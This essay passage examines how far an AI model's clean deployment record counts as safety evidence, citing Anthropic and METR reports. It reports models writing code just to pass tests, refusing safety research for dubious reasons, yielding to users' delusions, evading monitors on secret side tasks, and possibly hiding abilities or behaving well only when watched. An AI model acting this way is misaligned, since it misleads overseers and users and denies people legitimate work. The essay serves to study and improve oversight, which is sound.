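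Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic found that the model tended to rebut simulated users' delusions gently. A larger investigation after the release found that it did so less reliably when a conversation continued and the user kept insisting. Anthropic found this fault through new tests, not complaints.

Track records still have some value here, because relatives and partners may notice problems that the user does not. Graders can notice them too, so a period in which they find no problems in the conversations they grade is much better evidence than a period without reports. The graded conversations also have to include long ones, which the first check of Opus 4 left out.

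### A model that expects to be watched

If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its behavior should get visibly worse after release, so the record of real use is especially valuable. Anthropic says it has seen no major change of this kind in past models. Problems that surfaced in use, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7's habit of writing code just to pass the tests, had generally appeared in testing too. The closest thing to a counterexample was Opus 4.5's tendency to refuse some safety research for dubious reasons, which Anthropic missed in its own tests but AISI found before release.

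The comparison fails if the model expects to be watched after release too. Anthropic acknowledges that a model could decide it cannot risk getting caught and do nothing noticeable for many months, but considers this very unlikely without earlier, clumsier failures. METR had pointed out in 2025 that a model might even hide its abilities while waiting for a better opportunity.

Much therefore depends on whether models can act in secret. The LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* (2026) explains that many of the arguments in Anthropic's August report conclude that a given kind of misbehavior is probably absent because no one has seen it and models probably cannot hide it. This reasoning would be circular if the only evidence that models can't hide things were that nobody had caught them doing so.

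Anthropic has other evidence from tests that ask a model to complete a secret side task while another model monitors it. Opus 4 did badly at this in 2025, but Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models. METR's preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade a monitor when its written reasoning was switched off. The defense was reasonable for Opus 4, but it gets weaker as models improve at concealment, so a developer has to repeat these tests for every release.

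### A successor that does longer tasks

An older model's record is evidence about a new model only to the extent that the two are similar. METR thought Opus 4.6 plausibly differed too much from Opus 4.5 for the older model's behavior to give strong assurance about the newer one. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) gave evidence from earlier models less weight for Claude Mythos Preview because the jump in ability was larger than in previous releases.

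A lack of reported problems on short tasks is also weaker evidence about long ones. Suppose a predecessor completed a million five-step tasks without an unwanted action. By the rule of three, the rate per step is below 3 in 5 million. If every step carries the same risk, a 2,000-step task would go wrong less than about 1 time in 830. But this limit doesn't cover failures that appear only late in a long run, such as forgotten instructions.

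Anthropic's defense is that progress is usually gradual, so each model's record covers most of what the next one will do. An assessor can discount the predecessor's record for the chance that it doesn't apply to the new model. Suppose the record would lower the probability of a problem from 10 to 1.5 percent if it applied fully, but there is an even chance that it doesn't apply at all. The probability should then be about 6 percent. Once the new model has its own record on long tasks, the assessor should use that instead.

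Anthropic's 2025 pilot report usefully sets out in advance conditions that would call its conclusions into doubt, such as training a new model with at least five times as many rounds of reinforcement learning (practice with scores). Anthropic judged that the report covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

### Questions for anyone who cites a clean record

- What exactly has not happened? "No major incidents" leaves out the cheating that METR saw. The definition should date from before the quiet period, so that nobody can adjust it to exclude an awkward case.
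- How many reports would you have expected by now if the problem existed? An answer below one means that the silence is weak evidence. Someone who has no estimate cannot say how much the record is worth.
- Which uses did nobody examine? The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap in safeguards that lasted eleven months. Anthropic had not considered the platforms involved when it wrote its February report. It later raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.
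- Where is the list of small incidents? A working channel brings in minor complaints and false alarms all the time, so a channel with no reports at all may be broken. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers asked Anthropic to put more effort into documenting incidents and sharing them, to make claims of having found nothing more convincing.
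- When did you last plant a problem to see whether anyone would find it, and how hard was it to find? Anthropic had tested its audit on models that it had trained to misbehave. METR replied that the planted behavior was so common and easy to trigger that catching it revealed little about rarer or subtler kinds.
- Whose record is it? The answer should name the model version, the harness, the languages and the length of the tasks, and say how each differs from the use that the safety case is meant to cover.
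- What would make you withdraw the claim, and who is looking for it?
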